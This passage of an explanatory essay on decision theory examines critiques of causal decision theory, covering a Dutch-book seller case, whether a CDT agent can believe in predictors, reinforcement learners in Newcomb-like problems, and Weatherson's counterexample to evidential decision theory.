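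Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other changes to CDT. One is to have the agent follow whatever policy it would have committed to before its first decision. It would then refuse to pay on Monday, but it would still lose on average when the seller simply offers the boxes. Oddly, this rule also lets a trivial earlier decision change what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Because its first decision came before the scan, it should take one box. If it had not faced the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it should take both boxes.

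The other change gives the agent several probability distributions instead of one. In some of them B1 is probably empty, and in others B2 is. If the agent judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option, it buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. The agent no longer maximises ordinary expected utility, since it turns down both of the seller's boxes even though at least one would be worth buying under any single distribution. Still, an agent like this can avoid the seller's trap without becoming a one-boxer. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they allow for this reply.

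### Can a CDT agent believe in a predictor of itself?

The stronger conclusion in the 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT is that CDT "can't believe in predictors". In its example, a predictor runs the same program before and after the agent chooses, then looks at what the agent did. According to the proposal, a CDT agent can't model the program's two outputs and its own choice as matching, and can't learn that they match however often it sees them do so.

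This claim runs together what the agent expects and what it supposes when comparing options. For an agent that expects to take two boxes, the results would be:

| | Program run before | Program run after | Look at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a CDT agent expects | Two | Two | Two |
| What it supposes if it took one box | Two | Two | One |
| What an FDT agent supposes if it took one box | One | One | One |

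The top row is open to any CDT agent, because CDT doesn't limit how strongly an agent may believe that a prediction will match its act. The Dutch book depends on such a belief. If the buyer thought the seller was only guessing which box the buyer would take, the buyer would expect to gain $0.50 on Tuesday and would not pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer.

The proposal is right about the middle row. The second run uses the agent's program, not its choice, so the act doesn't cause the result even though the act comes first. A CDT agent therefore holds both runs fixed and evaluates one-boxing by imagining a mismatch that it thinks will almost never happen. Defenders of CDT will say that working out the effects of an act always requires this.

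A CDT agent can also fail to use its belief in the predictor before it chooses. On Tuesday it may choose B2 because it thought it was unlikely to do so, even though B2 looks worse as its intention becomes firmer. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that this "decision dependence" arises from CDT's own formula together with a standard rule for updating probabilities. Under Joyce's principle of Full Information, quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, agents should act only on assessments that use all the free and relevant evidence about what their acts would cause. An agent that follows this principle uses its belief in the predictor to estimate what is in the boxes, but applies the same estimate to every option.

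Watching the predictor can also change the agent's beliefs. After 990 correct forecasts in 1,000 rounds, the agent will expect the next one to be correct. But this record doesn't show what the predictor would have forecast if the agent had acted differently. An experimenter could find out by assigning acts at random after the forecasts, and CDT would recommend one-boxing only if the forecasts still matched the acts.

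### Would repeated play teach it to change?

A CDT agent that accepts the seller's offer 100 times loses about $25 and can see the loss, so it may pay to avoid further offers or commit itself before her next prediction. If she bases her predictions on past purchases, it may also decline today so that she fills both boxes tomorrow. The agent has causal reasons for all of these actions, but they don't change how it values a purchase once she has made her last prediction.

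A simpler learner might do better because it has no causal graph. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested standard algorithms on Newcomb's problem and report that the algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility solution", which in Nozick's terms means taking one box.

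In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show that the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. In their setting, rewards may depend on both the learner's action and its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In one example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't notice and there are fewer accidents. But if it is known to drive carefully every day, other drivers may cut in front of it.

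They study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability c with which the learner takes one box. A full box is worth 10 and the extra money is worth 5, so the average rewards are:

| c | After taking one box | After taking two | Overall |
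|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For every value of c, the learner finds that taking two boxes yields 5 more reward than taking one, so it takes two boxes more often. As it does, its overall reward falls from as much as 10 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that certain learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given that policy. The result covers any learner that in the long run almost always takes an action with nearly the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, so such a learner can't settle on one-boxing, which earns more.

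This requires the learner to keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more. Such learners satisfy only the weaker condition that all the actions they still take pay equally well.

Some learners never settle on a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action that looks best, except for occasional random trials that become rarer over time. It never chooses evenly between the cities, so it can't settle on that policy. In simulations, learners that shift their probabilities more smoothly often reach a ratifiable mixture if they reduce their experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these learners fail, because updates near the only ratifiable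 policy tend to push them away from it.

Even the share of time a learner spends on each action may not settle. In one experiment, a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies its probabilities, and losing lowers its reward ten times as much as winning raises it. The learner keeps switching its favourite action, and the cycles get longer. Bell and colleagues believe that this never stops but have not proved it.

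The learner takes two boxes because the predictor knows its probabilities but not which action it will draw from them. A footnote in their paper considers the more usual predictor, who forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, however the learner draws it. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is followed by far more money on average than two-boxing, so a learner that explores enough will learn to take one box. By the same reasoning, it would stop buying the seller's boxes once it found that it loses 25 cents per purchase on average.

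The success of a learner that treats the average reward after an action as the value of that action would not refute CDT, because the learner ignores what caused the reward. In the smoking lesion problem, it could learn to abstain from smoking for no benefit if the lesion affected even its experimental choices.

The result also depends on what the learner scores. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners usually settle on the policy with the best average results. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking two. The rewards don't determine what the learner should score, and choosing that is much like choosing the decision node.

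*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans with a lower bound on expected reward instead of a single expected value. The agent applies to policies an idea similar to the earlier suggestion that a CDT agent should use several probability distributions.

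### Does a predictable loss refute a theory?

Followers of EDT can lose predictably too. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game with a fair coin that only the player sees. The player says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
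|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, an EDT player reasons that if it says "Down", the demon has probably foreseen this and will guess tails, for a payoff of 44. If it says "Up", the demon learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, for an average of 34. The EDT player therefore says "Down" after tails, and averages 42 over both results of the coin. A player who always says "Up" averages 127. Gallow's version of CDT recommends always saying "Up", and so would FDT if it compared whole strategies in advance.

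If we reduce the 400 to 50, always saying "Up" averages only 39.5, and the EDT player does better. Yet EDT and Gallow's theory recommend the same acts as before, because they disagree only after tails and the changed payoff arises only after heads. Weatherson concludes that an EDT theorist can't consistently use average earnings to refute CDT. He doesn't extend this conclusion to Levinstein and Soares, whose theory also judges a choice by outcomes that are no longer possible.

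Agents that follow FDT sometimes give money away as well. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows the updateless version of FDT gives up $100 after tails and gets nothing back, but its defenders can reply that the same strategy would have earned $10,000 on heads. The CDT agent that buys a box on Tuesday has no similar gain to offset its loss. On Monday it expected the purchase to lose money, and it expects this again as soon as it has paid. This refutes CDT only if a rational agent never knowingly accepts an avoidable loss of this kind. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that many people accept expected utility theory partly because of Dutch books, so it would be odd for them to ignore this one. A defender of CDT who rejects the premise about avoidable losses has to accept the loss as a drawback of the theory, while one who changes the theory to avoid the loss is no longer defending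 the version that the seller exploits.
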